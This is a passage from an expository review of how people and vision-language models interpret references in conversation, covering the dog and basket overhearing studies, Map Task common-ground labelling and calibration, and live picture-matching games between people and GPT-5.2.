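In the basket example, the value of a partner model depends on what the woman says and whether the robot can ask what she means. Suppose the history is right and she means basket 2 nine times in ten when she says "round". A robot that ignores the history and acts will fetch basket 1, for an average loss of 0.9. A robot that uses the history has an average loss of 0.1, so the partner model reduces the loss by 0.8. But if the robot can ask, one that ignores the history will do so, for a loss of 0.2, and the partner model reduces the loss by only 0.1. If she says "square", both robots fetch the right basket and the partner model makes no difference.

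Like the word "square", fully specified tasks leave little to infer. When someone asks an assistant to convert a file to a named format or work out a sum, the assistant gains nothing by modelling that person. The same holds when a speaker describes an object in enough detail that any stranger could find it, although she uses more words than she would if she had modelled her partner. An experiment built only from such tasks would find no benefit from partner modelling, but it would be wrong to generalize that result to tasks that leave more to infer.

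Even when a task's goal is wide open, some steps may hardly depend on it. In the Minecraft study, almost any house needs a foundation, so an assistant can dig one knowing very little about the blueprint, whereas the final decorations require specific information. An assistant that is good at foundations could save its partner a lot of work and appear to understand her. Asking questions can also reduce the need to infer intent. When a partner is available and doesn't mind answering, asking provides most of the benefit of a partner model. The model is useful mainly when questions are slow or tiresome, or when the robot is so sure of the wrong basket that it wouldn't ask.

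## Finding the right object by reading other people's conversations

The calculations in the previous section assume a listener who already knows which baskets are round and which have lids. A robot has to get this from a camera image and also work out which part of a conversation is about which basket. If it gets either wrong, it will reason about the speaker from false premises.

*LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested both steps by using seven vision-language models as overhearers. The models read conversations in which one person described pictures of dogs or baskets to another, and had to pick the same pictures as the listener. They could not ask anything, so poor questions can't explain their failures.

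### Ten pairs, ten dogs and ten baskets

Calion Lockridge and Susan Brennan recorded the conversations at Stony Brook University in 2001 but never published them, so the models cannot have seen them in training. Ten pairs of undergraduates sat in separate rooms and talked over an audio link. Each pair did four rounds with the dogs and four with the baskets, for a total of 80 dialogues and almost 28,000 words. The director had ten pictures, and the matcher had the same ten plus three extra, so the pair could not get the last target by elimination and had to discuss every one.

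All ten pairs matched every picture correctly in every round. They also used fewer and fewer words, as the tangram pairs had. Directors went from about 40 words per basket in round 1 to 15 in round 4, and from 46 words per dog to 14.

For each round, a model received the full transcript and one image of all 13 pictures in a numbered grid. It had to list the numbers of the ten targets in the order the director described them. It then continued to the next round in the same chat, up to round 4. Some runs began with round 1, while others began with round 2, 3 or 4 to make the model like an overhearer who arrives late. Wang and colleagues rearranged the pictures before every round and ran each version of the test five times with different arrangements.

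The three large proprietary models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Their average accuracy on a single round ranged from 45.8% (Claude, on round 4 of the dogs without reading the earlier rounds) to 76.5% (Gemini, on round 2 of the baskets after reading round 1). Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, did much worse, with a best average of 42.8% from Qwen2.5-VL-32B. In one condition, Pixtral-12B scored 4.4%, below the roughly 8% expected from random guessing.

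The pairs' 100% is a harsh standard for these scores, because the matchers could ask questions and the models could not. Wang and colleagues did not have the resources to test people as overhearers on the same transcripts, and results from other materials are only a rough substitute. In *Idiosyncratic but not opaque*, by Boyce, Prystawski and colleagues, people recruited online read chat messages about one tangram at a time, from games they had not played in, and chose the right figure out of 12 in 62% of cases. Photographs of dogs are probably easier than tangrams, but nobody knows by how much for these conversations. Wang and colleagues' study therefore shows that the models did worse than the matchers, but not how they compare with human overhearers.

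### Did reading more rounds help?

By round 4, the pairs left out most of what they had said in round 1, so an overhearer has to fill it in from the earlier conversations. Wang and colleagues concluded, by a strict standard, that the models failed to improve consistently as they read more. They fitted a straight line to each model's accuracy over the rounds, separately for every starting round and for dogs and baskets, and looked for a significant upward slope each time. Only GPT-4o-mini met this standard, and only on baskets.

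The large models look better in the runs that began with round 1. Five of their six slopes were significant, with gains of 1.9 to 3.5 percentage points per round. Schober and Clark's human overhearers went from about 80% to about 90% over four rounds, so the best model gained at about the same rate from a lower starting point. Runs that began later had only two or three rounds to fit a line through, which makes a real gain easier to miss.

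Round 4 gives clearer evidence that the large models used what they had read. Compared with starting at round 4, reading rounds 1 to 3 first raised the scores of all three by 8 to 16 points, depending on the model and the pictures. The earlier rounds hurt Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the smallest model in the study, lowering its accuracy on round 4 of the baskets by 10 points.

No model did significantly better starting from round 1 than from round 2, even though first-round descriptions are the longest and should be the easiest to follow without any history. Gemini did 7 points worse on the baskets when it started from round 1. Pairs often tried several descriptions in round 1 before they found one that worked, so the extra text may have included a lot of misleading detail.

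### The same conversation with the pictures rearranged

Early trials had suggested that the models were sensitive to the arrangement of the pictures. To measure this, Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash each pair's first-round conversation 30 times, changing only the arrangement. On average, the middle half of the scores for one conversation spanned 21.5 points for baskets and 18.5 for dogs, or about two objects out of ten.

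A model with an independent 70% chance of finding each object would produce a spread of about 20 points. So rearranging the grid changed the scores roughly as much as redrawing the result for every object at random would have. Some of the variation may not come from the arrangement, since these models don't always repeat their answers even at settings meant to remove randomness.

One possible explanation is the way models take in images. *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (2026) tests the CLIP family, models that score how well a text fits an image. It places a single object of fixed size in either the middle cell of a grid or the outer ring, and measures the difference in performance as "center bias". A similar bias might affect chat models that search a grid of 13 baskets, but this is still a guess.

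Scores also varied greatly depending on which pair's conversation the model read. GPT-4o scored 32 points higher on pair 1's basket conversation than on pair 2's. Gemini's largest gap was 55 points, between pairs 1 and 6. Wang and colleagues found no significant correlation between difficulty and a conversation's length or number of turns, although ten pairs are too few to reveal a modest one. Which conversations were hard also depended on the model. GPT-4o did equally well on pairs 2 and 6, while Gemini scored 42 points higher on pair 2 than on pair 6.

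A demonstration with one pair and one arrangement could therefore make the same model look capable or incapable, depending on which were chosen. The household robot could fetch a different basket if someone moved the baskets along the shelf, even though the woman's words stayed the same.

### Locating the fault

Wang and colleagues then varied the task in seven ways, using GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL-32B. The table shows by how many percentage points each variation raised or lowered accuracy. They ran the one-object-at-a-time version only on round 1, and the other rows are for round 4. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

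| Variation | GPT-4o, baskets | GPT-4o, dogs | Qwen, baskets | Qwen, dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One object's conversation at a time | +4.4 | +15.8* | +17.0* | +13.4* |
| Only the ten targets in the picture | +13.6* | +12.8* | +12.4* | +8.4* |
| All four transcripts at once | −25.8* | −19.8* | −15.2* | −11.2* |
| Correct answers after each round | −1.2 | −1.8 | −1.4 | −2.0 |
| Transcript rewritten as formal text | −2.6 | 0.0 | −0.2 | +0.4 |
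| Summaries instead of dialogue | +1.6 | −1.0 | −1.8 | −6.0 |
| Same arrangement in every round | −2.2 | −1.4 | +1.6 | 0.0 |

Untidy spoken language was not the main obstacle, since accuracy did not change significantly in any round when GPT-4.1 rewrote the transcripts as polished text. Replacing the dialogue with a summary of each description, which removed the interaction altogether, significantly improved accuracy in only two of 16 comparisons.

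Presenting one object at a time helped much more, except for GPT-4o on baskets, where the gain was too small to be significant. This version kept the original dialogue, with its hesitations and questions, but a person had already cut it into ten pieces, so the model didn't have to find where the talk about one object ended and the next began. This may explain only part of the gain, because the summaries were also separate for each object, and in round 1 they added only 3 to 6 points when the model received all ten together. Much of the difficulty may therefore lie in handling ten descriptions in one answer. But the summaries could also have lost useful details, which would hide part of the benefit of cutting the dialogue.

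The results from giving models all four transcripts at once fit this explanation. Wang and colleagues tested whether seeing the later conversations would help a model interpret the earlier ones. Accuracy did not change significantly in round 1, and it fell in every later round. They infer that the models cannot combine information across rounds. But the model also had to produce 40 answers in one reply, using four pictures with four different numberings, so it may instead have mixed up the pictures or their numbers.

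Wang and colleagues suggest that visually identifying individual objects may not be the bottleneck, because separate descriptions helped so much. This seems too generous, at least for Qwen. No open-weight model averaged more than 42.8% in the main experiment, so a gain of 17 points cannot have taken Qwen above 60% on baskets. By the same reasoning, GPT-4o cannot have got past 81%. Even when given one description at a time, both models missed many baskets that the matchers had found.

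The three extra pictures also made the task harder. Removing them raised GPT-4o's accuracy on baskets by more than 10 points in three of the four rounds. Guessing at random from ten pictures instead of 13 would raise accuracy by only about 2 points. Some of the remaining gain could come from elimination, since each of the ten pictures now had to be the answer exactly once, but the models had probably also been mistaking the extra baskets for targets.

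Models also struggle to tell similar objects apart in tests without any conversation. In RefCOCO, a standard benchmark, a model reads a short phrase and locates the object in a photograph. *Ref-Adv* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that RefCOCO's photographs often contain few similar objects and that its phrases often include more clues than a model needs. The Ref-Adv benchmark is closer to a shelf of baskets, because it adds hard distractors and gives only enough information to identify the target. In a comparison in *ReferFlow* (2026), a newer model, Qwen3.5-27B, scored 92.5% on RefCOCO but 66.7% on Ref-Adv.

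Tangrams are harder still for models that only match text to images. *TRACE* (Bingham, 2026) gave six such models a director's first description and asked them to rank 12 silhouettes. The models ranked the right one first in 15% to 39% of cases, while people who chose after the first message, without any discussion, were right 77% of the time. The paper also tested a method that used no trained vision model for matching. It searched the web for pictures that fitted the description and compared them with the silhouettes using older image-processing formulas, and it did as well as the best of the six models. None of these systems had any conversation to track, so their errors must have come from failing to connect a phrase like "guy walking with a flag" to a black shape.

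The 2025 models had at least two problems. They lost accuracy when given many descriptions at once, and they often picked the wrong object even when given only one. For Qwen, the second problem was the larger one.

### When the transcript includes the answers

*Context informs pragmatic interpretation in vision–language models* (Tan, Prystawski and colleagues, 2025) reports much better results from open-weight models on tangrams, which ought to be harder than dogs. The researchers used ten games that people had played online by chat, each with six rounds of 12 figures. They gave a model one image of the figures, labelled A to L, along with the earlier messages and the correct letter for each. They then gave it a new message and took the probability it assigned to the correct letter as its accuracy.

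Without any earlier messages, the four models did only slightly better than chance (8.3%). With the earlier part of the same game, they improved quickly and reached about 80%, except for Qwen2.5-VL-32B. That model, the open-weight model that did best on the dogs and baskets, got much worse in later rounds, perhaps because the context had grown so long.

The content of the history mattered more than its length. When Tan and colleagues replaced it with messages from other games, accuracy was only 30% to 50%. It was also low when the history came from the right game but left out every earlier mention of the target figure. The models were evidently learning what those players called that figure. They could not work this out from how the players described the other eleven figures, which makes sense if players agree on each name separately.

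History may have helped a lot here but little with the baskets because the models in this experiment received the correct answers and the tangrams kept their letters throughout. If an earlier message about "the ice skater" came with the answer F, a model could answer F to the next "ice skater" without looking at the picture again. This shortcut requires both conditions, and Wang and colleagues tried them only separately. Giving the correct answers brought no improvement, but the baskets were rearranged between rounds, so a model could use an old answer of 7 only by looking up which basket had been number 7 and finding it again in the new picture. When they kept the arrangement fixed, they did not give the answers.

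Tan and colleagues also tested their models on the text alone, without the image. All four were at or near chance in the first round, and in later rounds they generally did worse than with the image. But Llama 3.2 mostly did better without it. Tan and colleagues also cite 2024 experiments by Yilun Hua and Yoav Artzi, in which models learned little or nothing over repeated rounds if the images changed places from trial to trial. The 80% is therefore good evidence that a model can look up an agreed name, but weaker evidence that it can see why the name fits.

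People reading the same transcripts did fairly well from the first round, when the models did poorly, and had less to gain from the history. People and models also made different mistakes. When Tan and colleagues split the human readers into two groups, the groups' accuracy on individual messages correlated at 0.42 for games in their original order, while the correlation between models and people was between 0.10 and 0.27. Compared with people, the models had particular trouble with some direction words, such as "behind", and with body parts such as "leg" and "arm", which take some imagination to see in a tangram. They had no special trouble with "person" or with "triangle", a shape that tangrams actually contain.

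Part of the difference may come from unequal feedback. The models always saw the correct letter, while people learned only whether their own choice was right. Someone who wrongly chose D for "the ice skater" knew only that it was one of the other eleven figures. When a figure came up again after a mistake, people got it right about half the time, and most of the models did better.

### The same dogs and baskets with newer models

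In *When Seeing Is Not Enough*, Wang and Rambow (2026) tested eight newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on the 2001 conversations. In the part of the study closest to the original, GPT-5.4 extracted the director's description of each object from the first-round transcripts. The new models then received these descriptions one at a time and chose from the same 13 pictures, but could not ask questions. The pairs' accuracy was again 100%.

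| Model | Dogs found | Baskets found |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 77% | 84% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 82% | 77% |
| GPT-5.4 | 71% | 78% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 59% | 70% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 69% | 61% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 59% | 60% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 53% | 44% |

Each percentage comes from 100 choices, so differences of a few points mean little. The best model now misses about one object in ten, and the open-weight models miss three to six in ten. Since these models had only one description to interpret at a time, most of the remaining errors must come from matching words to pictures. But the extracted descriptions left out what the matchers said, some of which had helped clarify what the director meant.

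Wang and Rambow did not repeat the test with whole transcripts, so it is unclear whether newer models still lose accuracy when they have to sort out ten descriptions at once. The study also does not include the strongest models released since then.

The models differed much more on tangrams than on baskets. On descriptions from pairs who had done well, Gemini 3.1 Pro was only 6 points behind the human matchers, but GPT-5.5 was 58 points behind. A model that is good at identifying baskets can evidently still be poor at seeing a person in a silhouette. More reasoning did not help GPT-5.4, which found 51% of the tangrams with no extra reasoning, 52% with a medium amount and 49% with a high amount.

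Wang and Rambow took three of the models through all four rounds and found that they could improve with repetition even when they had no chance to ask questions, though not equally on every set of pictures. The shorter phrases that pairs settle on in later rounds therefore no longer reliably hinder a model that has read the earlier rounds.

Wang and Rambow also had GPT-5.4 write new descriptions of all the objects. Models were generally more accurate with these than with the human ones. The pictures were the same, so part of the earlier shortfall must have come from how people had described them. But the comparison slightly favors GPT-5.4, which was told to make every description unambiguous, while the human directors could leave gaps for their partners to ask about.

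## Telling what two partners could share from what they have agreed

A listener can find an object that fits a description perfectly and still have the wrong one, because the speaker may be looking at something the listener cannot see. This mistake was unlikely in the picture-matching tests, where both partners had almost the same pictures, but the Map Task is designed to make it likely.

The Human Communication Research Centre (HCRC) in Scotland recorded 128 Map Task conversations between 64 Glasgow undergraduates. In each, two people sat facing each other, each with a map that the other couldn't see. The instruction giver's map showed a route, which the follower had to draw on his own map. The experimenters told the pairs that their maps differed but left them to discover how.

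About half of the landmarks are identical on both maps. Others appear on only one map, or have different labels, such as "old mill" and "mill wheel". The most misleading are 16 landmarks that appear twice on the giver's map but only once on the follower's. Suppose the giver says "go to the parked van" and means the upper of her two vans. The follower's map has only the lower one, so he says okay and heads there. The design makes this mistake more likely, because the van on both maps is the one farther from the route.

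The rule for when to ask doesn't help the follower. If he considers only what is on his map, he gives the lower van a probability of 1 and sees no reason to ask. To see one, he would have to allow for a van that isn't on his map.

The lower van is potential common ground, something the partners could both be talking about. It becomes established common ground only when they have given each other enough evidence that they both mean that van.

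### Recording what each partner had in mind

To study such cases, *Grounded Misunderstandings in Asymmetric Dialogue* (Li, Gatt and Poesio, 2025) labelled 13,077 referring expressions from the 128 conversations. For each one, GPT-5 recorded which landmark the speaker meant and which one the listener took it to be. An expression is aligned if both partners have the same landmark in mind (72.1% of cases) and misunderstood if they have different ones in mind (1.8%). The remaining 26.0% are pending, perhaps because the listener can't find the landmark or the speaker is only asking whether it exists. Misunderstandings made up 12.0% of references to landmarks that appeared twice on the giver's map, but 0.2% of references to landmarks that were identical on both maps.

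Partners can also lose an agreement they have reached. In one conversation, the giver mentioned "a vast meadow", meaning the lower of her two, and the follower thought of the upper one, the only one he had. He said his was just below the blacksmith's and she went along with that, so for a while they both meant the upper meadow. Later she mentioned a vast meadow again, meaning the lower one, and he could not place it. Zhu, Rim and Pustejovsky (2026), in *From Propositional to Perceptual Asymmetry*, traced each landmark through each conversation. Partners lost an agreement in 39% of cases where the giver had the landmark twice, compared with 10% for identical landmarks.

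The labels are mostly accurate, but one of the researchers checked 504 of them and found errors in 5.6%. That error rate is high relative to a category that makes up only 1.8% of the data. GPT-5 could also see both maps, and it seems to have overestimated how much each partner knew. In one conversation, the giver mistook the finish for the start, and the labels don't reflect the resulting confusion, which lasted for nearly half the conversation.

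### What the maps did to the answers

Li, Gatt and Poesio (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Sharing*, used these labels to test five open vision-language models with 2 to 12 billion parameters. They gave each model part of a conversation with one expression marked and asked, yes or no, whether both partners took that expression to mean the same landmark. The correct answer was "no" for both pending and misunderstood cases.

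Most of the analysis concerns Qwen3-VL-8B, the best of the five in early trials. In the runs described here, it read the conversation from the start to the end of the current leg of the route, which often included the partners' next few remarks. The main score was macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no". Each F1 score combines precision (the share of the model's answers of that kind that are right) with recall (the share of cases calling for that answer that receive it). A model that always answered "yes" would be right 72.1% of the time but have a macro-F1 of only about .42.

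Adding both maps raised Qwen3-VL-8B's macro-F1 from .591 to .671. Recall on aligned cases rose from .590 to .822 (about 2,200 more cases recognized), but recall on non-aligned cases fell from .677 to .518 (about 580 more missed). The average of the two recalls rose from .63 to .67, so the maps helped the model tell the cases apart slightly better, but their main effect was to make it more likely to label any case as aligned.

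Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a wrong yes does. Suppose, as with the baskets, that a mistake carries a penalty of 1 and a question a penalty of 0.2. An assistant that asked whenever this model's answer was no would incur an average penalty of about 0.19 per expression, with or without the maps, compared with 0.20 if it asked every time.

The next table shows how the answers changed with other kinds of map information. The last three columns give the percentage of correct answers for each kind of case.

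| Map information | Said yes | Aligned | Pending | Misunderstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.5% | 59.0% | 69.1% | 47.3% |
| Both maps | 72.7% | 82.2% | 52.3% | 45.6% |
| Giver's map only | 79.1% | 87.9% | 44.1% | 37.2% |
| Follower's map only | 79.4% | 87.2% | 41.9% | 25.5% |
| Landmark names as text | 67.5% | 75.6% | 54.4% | 37.2% |
| Names and differences as text | 71.6% | 81.0% | 54.0% | 36.8% |
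| Blank images | 18.4% | 22.0% | 91.3% | 86.6% |
| Maps from another pair | 19.3% | 22.2% | 88.6% | 85.8% |

The model answered "no" more than 80% of the time when given blank images or maps with unrelated landmarks, so images alone don't make it say "yes". A list of landmark names without an image raised the share of "yes" answers almost as much as the real maps did. The bias therefore comes from learning what is on the maps, whether the model sees it or reads it. Although the longer text stated which landmark appeared twice on the giver's map, the model recognized fewer misunderstandings with that text than with no map information.

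Li and colleagues conclude that the model treats a landmark's presence on both maps as evidence of mutual understanding. The single-map results suggest a cruder rule, in which finding one object that fits the words is enough. The follower's map alone doesn't show whether the giver has the landmark too, yet the model answered yes more often with only that map than with both.

This is worrying for an assistant, which normally has only its own view. If a household robot's camera shows one round basket with a lid, a robot that reasons like this will take it for the agreed basket, although the woman may be thinking of another one in the car. The robot would need to record whether it can see a candidate separately from whether she has confirmed it. It would also help if the robot simply said where the basket it sees is, as the follower did with his meadow.

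With both maps, the loss was almost entirely in the pending cases, and the small drop for misunderstandings was not statistically significant. According to Zhu and colleagues, 1,604 of the 3,403 pending expressions are questions or statements about whether a landmark exists, such as "Do you have a parked van?" The models were instructed to count these as "no". But if the follower replies that he has one, a reader could reasonably think the partners now mean the same van. Some of the errors may therefore come from applying the labelling rule differently, and the published breakdown does not separate these errors from the rest.

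### How sure the model was

An assistant could make up for a tendency to say yes if it knew when it was likely to be wrong. Calibration error measures how far a model's confidence is from its actual accuracy. The researcher sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence, compares each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that were right, and averages the gaps:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\bigr|$$

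Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$, and $N$ is the total. Confidence is the probability the model gave to the answer it chose.

Giving Qwen3-VL-8B maps lowered its calibration error on aligned cases but raised it on non-aligned ones. Without maps, the error was .263 on aligned cases and .235 on non-aligned ones. With both maps, it was .094 and .403, and with only the follower's map, it was .061 and .524. Li and colleagues call this the strongest evidence that the model over-predicts alignment.

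However, splitting the cases by their true answer exaggerates the contrast. A forecaster who said yes to every expression with 72.1% confidence, and was right 72.1% of the time, would have an overall calibration error of zero, but an error of about .28 on aligned cases and .72 on the others. The overall figures are safer to interpret. With both maps, the model was 91% confident on average and right 74% of the time. It was already badly overconfident without them, with 86% average confidence and 61% accuracy.

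In the basket example, a robot should ask if its chance of being right is below 80%. A robot that believes it is 91% likely to be right when the true chance is 74% will act when it should have asked.

### The first mention and the fifth

Partners agree on more as they talk, so a model that follows the conversation should change its answers when a landmark is mentioned again. The probability that Qwen3-VL-8B gave to "yes" did rise over repeated mentions. Much of that rise is correct, although Li and colleagues describe it as growing over-prediction. *Gaze as Evidence for Common Grounding* (Li, Gatt and Poesio, 2026) reports that, in the 46 conversations with gaze records for both partners, 30% of first mentions were aligned, compared with 59% of second mentions and 85% of mentions from the fourth on.

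Compared with this, the model's answers changed too little. With map information, the probability it gave to "yes" was already above one half at the first mention and rose by only 3 to 12 percentage points by the ninth mention or later. Without maps, it rose from .42 to .60. So the model's worst error comes early, when one partner has just introduced a landmark and the other has had little chance to respond.

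Consistent with this, reading more of the conversation helped the model less when it had both maps. Going from the shortest excerpt to the longest raised macro-F1 by .152 without maps, but by only .078 with both. The model seems to have relied on the maps for part of what it could have learned from the conversation.

### Do other models make the same mistake?

The other four models behaved less consistently. Maps raised the share of yes answers from 48% to 71% for Qwen3-VL-2B but lowered it from 37% to 23% for Qwen3-VL-4B. Maps also raised the share for both Gemma 3 models, but only to 40% for the 4B model and 23% for the 12B model. Since 72% of cases were aligned, these models underestimated common ground.

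The Gemma models were worse at reading the maps, which may explain part of the difference. Poor map reading can't explain Qwen3-VL-4B's score, since that model was the best of the five at listing landmark names. Model size did not predict the scores either. The smallest Qwen did better with maps than the 4B version, and the smaller Gemma did better than the larger one.

All five models fit on a single graphics processor, ran without extended reasoning and had to answer with one word, so their results don't show how a much larger model would behave, or one that works through each partner's view before answering. Zhu and colleagues tested three larger models on 200 of the labelled expressions. Half were aligned references to identical landmarks, and half were misunderstood references to landmarks that appeared twice on the giver's map. When given both maps, GPT-5 caught 35% of the misunderstandings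 and Qwen3.6-35B caught 51%. Neither is clearly better than the 46% for Qwen3-VL-8B, although that model was tested on different cases and often saw the partners' next remarks. GPT-5 had produced nearly all of the labels itself, but for that task it saw the later remarks and answered a series of smaller questions first. How a developer poses the problem may therefore matter as much as which model they use. Neither study included the stronger models released in the second half of 2026.

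Zhu and colleagues conclude that models do better with one partner's view than with both. With only the giver's map, all three models scored above .90 on F1, far higher than with both maps. But with one map they were also answering a different question, whether the expression was ambiguous on that map, and they could answer it by counting the vans. In slides for an August 2026 talk, Zhu and colleagues report asking Qwen3.6 the same question in both conditions, whether the partners meant the same landmark. Its F1 was .41 with the giver's map and .37 with both, so most of the advantage had gone.

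They also had models find the referent on each map separately, then compared the two results. This way, GPT-5 and the open model Gemma-4-31B each flagged all 13 mismatches that the partners later repaired. When given both maps at once, GPT-5 flagged 12 and Gemma flagged 5. This is a sensible way to keep the two views apart, but the count doesn't penalize false alarms, so a method that flagged every expression would also have found all 13.

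### Signs of trouble in a text chat

Partners can also mean different things when there is no map or picture. Sarkar, Srikanth and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Common Ground Misalignment in Goal-Oriented Dialog*, studied 200 online chats in which one person helped another with the Ubuntu operating system. Human annotators found 238 instances of conversational friction, disruptions caused by partners having different beliefs about what they share.

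GPT-4o, the best of the models tested, reported 495 instances. Even under a lenient rule that accepted any overlap, it found only 44% of the real ones, and about a third of its reports were right. Some of its false alarms may be defensible, since the annotators did not always agree. GPT-4o tended to report problems that weren't there, perhaps because it was instructed to look for them, while Qwen3-VL-8B erred in the opposite direction. Both models were poor at identifying which exchanges had gone wrong.

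GPT-4o did better when somebody openly said they were lost. An explicit request for clarification appeared in 77% of the instances it caught and 65% of those it missed. It also did better early in a chat. The instances it caught began about 35% of the way through on average, and those it missed began about halfway, when understanding them depends on more of the earlier conversation.

The model missed one misunderstanding over an ordinary phrase. A helper said that the user could check a connection with a program called nmap, and the user replied "how about nmap?" The user wanted to know how to use it, but the helper took the question as a suggestion and answered "yeah, i said nmap".

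A model can find the right place in the chat and still misdiagnose the problem. Two Linux experts compared 64 of GPT-4o's explanations with human ones and judged 58% equivalent, 34% somewhat similar and 8% dissimilar. In one chat, a helper told a user to try a command, and the user typed the word "try" as part of it. The computer reported that there was no such command, and the helper resent the command without "try". GPT-4o noticed the problem but attributed it to a possible mistake in running the command. An assistant that made this diagnosis might well tell the user to run the command again.

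## People and models matching pictures in live conversation

The models in the last two sections read finished conversations, so they could not ask the speakers anything and the speakers could not adjust to them. In the basket experiment, Zeng and colleagues removed both limits by putting GPT-5.2, a 2025 model from OpenAI, into live typed conversations with people and with copies of itself. The model was the director in some pairs and the matcher in others.

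### The pairs and their instructions

Thirty-two pairs consisted of two people. In 22 human-AI pairs, a person described the baskets to GPT-5.2, and in 17 AI-human pairs, GPT-5.2 described them to a person. The remaining 18 pairs consisted of two AIs. Partners kept their roles for all four rounds, which gave 356 dialogues.

Each pair did the tangram task with 12 baskets, which reappeared in a new order every round. The matcher also had baskets that were never targets (four according to the paper's text, six in its picture of the materials). Both partners could write as much as they liked, and they saw their score after each round.

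The researchers recruited people through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies. Participants knew their partner could be a person or an AI, but not which. The researchers discarded sessions in which people cheated or ignored the instructions, so the human scores come from people who took the task seriously. Of the 53 human-human pairs they offered places to, 32 gave usable data.

GPT-5.2 received the same task instructions as the people, plus some advice on conversation. It was told to be "concise but informative", prefer short turns, compare baskets with each other or with familiar objects, and never say that it was an AI. Before each message, it also had to fill in a form. As director, it listed the features the target shared with other baskets, the features that set the target apart, and the baskets the matcher might confuse it with. The researchers set the model's built-in reasoning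 to "none", the lowest level, because people expect quick replies in conversation, but filling in the form still made the model do some reasoning.

People could scroll back through the current round but had to remember earlier ones. GPT-5.2 received the full text of both partners' messages since the start.

### Five measures

Accuracy is the percentage of the 12 positions that the matcher filled correctly. Effort is measured by the number of words and the number of turns in a round, where a turn is everything one partner writes before the other replies. The last two measures concern the descriptions. GPT-5 extracted each description from the transcripts, and the researchers counted its content words, which exclude words like "the" and "with". They had checked the extraction on the 2001 dog and basket conversations, where it agreed closely with human annotators (an F1 score of 0.86).

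The fifth measure is lexical overlap. If $W_i$ is the collection of content words used for a basket in round $i$, counting repeats, then

$$\text{overlap}_i = \frac{|W_{i-1} \cap W_i|}{|W_i|}$$

Suppose a director says "round wicker basket with a dark handle" in round 1 and "round basket with a dark handle and a thin rim" in round 2. The second description has six content words, four of them from the first, so the overlap is 0.67. If she had said only "dark round basket", it would have been 1. Dropping words doesn't lower the score, but adding new ones does. However, a director who pasted in the same long paragraph every round would also score 1, and a pair that switched to a good new nickname would score 0 the first time they used it, so Zeng and colleagues read overlap together with length.

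### Results for each kind of pair

The table gives the average change per round, from a straight line fitted to each measure. An asterisk marks a statistically significant trend.

| Pair type | Accuracy (points) | Words | Turns | Content words in descriptions | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-human | +4.0* | −74.9* | −4.1* | −36.6* | 0.0 |
| AI-AI | −5.3* | +10.6 | −0.3 | −1.8 | 0.0 |
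| AI-human (AI directs) | −15.3* | −24.7 | +0.2 | −37.3* | −0.1* |
| Human-AI (human directs) | −1.1 | −129.1 | −5.7* | −32.0* | 0.0 |

Human pairs' accuracy rose from 80% in round 1 to over 90% in round 4. They used roughly 450 words in the first round and fewer in each later one. More than half the words in each description came from the previous round, so the pairs were shortening their earlier descriptions instead of writing new ones. The tangram studies found the same pattern, which appears here in typed chat between strangers.

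AI-AI pairs started with higher accuracy, but it fell over the four rounds, from 92.2% to 90.1%, 84.4% and then 76.6%. They misplaced about one basket in the first round and nearly three in the last. They used about 1,350 words in round 1, three times as many as people, and about 1,380 in round 4. Each basket took about 37 content words in every round. Word overlap between rounds was around 0.6, so about 15 of those 37 words were new each time.

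The AI-human pairs did worst over time. They began at 85% and lost about 15 points a round, which would put them near 40% by the end. They used twice as many words as human pairs but about the same number of turns. The AI's descriptions got shorter in round 2 and then stayed about the same length. Overlap started at the human level and dropped in rounds 3 and 4, so GPT-5.2 was using new words for baskets that its partner had already found.

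Human-AI pairs had the lowest accuracy in round 1 and did not improve. They also wrote the most words and took the most turns in every round. Much of the extra text must have been questions, answers and confirmations, because the descriptions by people directing an AI had only about 100 more content words per round than those by people directing other people.

In round 1, GPT-5.2 did very well as a matcher with descriptions from another copy of itself, but poorly with descriptions from people. When it was the director, human matchers did slightly better with its first descriptions than with those from human directors (85% compared with 80%). Wang and Rambow similarly found that models did better with GPT-5.4's descriptions than with people's. An assistant is usually the matcher, since people tell it what they want. GPT-5.2 had trouble in that role from the start, while its directing only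 went wrong later.

### What happened in the transcripts

An AI-AI pair discussed a picnic basket with its lid open. In round 1, the director described its boxy shape, its hinged lid, which way the lid had flipped and the tall handle in the middle. In round 4, the director repeated all of these details and added that the basket was like a little suitcase. The matcher repeated most of the description, then asked whether this was the basket with the flap open to the right. By round 4, human pairs often needed only a short name and "done".

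Human matchers nearly always replied with something like "ok" or "got it", while AI matchers wrote replies such as "Placed the tall open cylindrical hamper-style basket with two small loop handles", followed by the rest of the description. In some sessions, the model ended every turn by asking for confirmation. Zeng and colleagues count this as a breach of Grice's maxim of quantity, because the model asked even when there was no doubt.

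The instructions probably encouraged it, though. The director was instructed to get the matcher to confirm each placement before moving on. The matcher had a form to fill in, and if only one basket seemed to fit, it had to write a question there confirming one of the basket's features. It was supposed to send the question only if needed, but a model that has just written a question will often send it.

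The instructions also limited how far the number of turns could fall. GPT-5.2 had to describe one basket per message and wait for a reply, so a round of 12 baskets took at least 24 turns. AI-AI pairs averaged 29.5 turns in round 1 and 28.4 in round 4. Zeng and colleagues take the lack of a decrease as a sign that the pairs failed to benefit from common ground, but the average could have fallen by only about five turns after round 1.

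GPT-5.2 could be slow to drop a detail when a person was directing. One director described a rabbit basket as "front facing" with red eyes, and the model asked whether it had little feet. The director said yes and included the feet in the next two descriptions. In round 4, the director left out the eyes and wrote only "9 is the front facing rabbit with feet." The model placed the basket and confirmed it as the rabbit "with red eyes and little feet". Zeng and colleagues interpret this as a person trying to settle on a name with a partner who is oblivious to the attempt. But the model had stopped asking about the feet by round 3, and it took the red eyes from earlier rounds, so it was evidently using the earlier conversation, though not to shorten its own messages.

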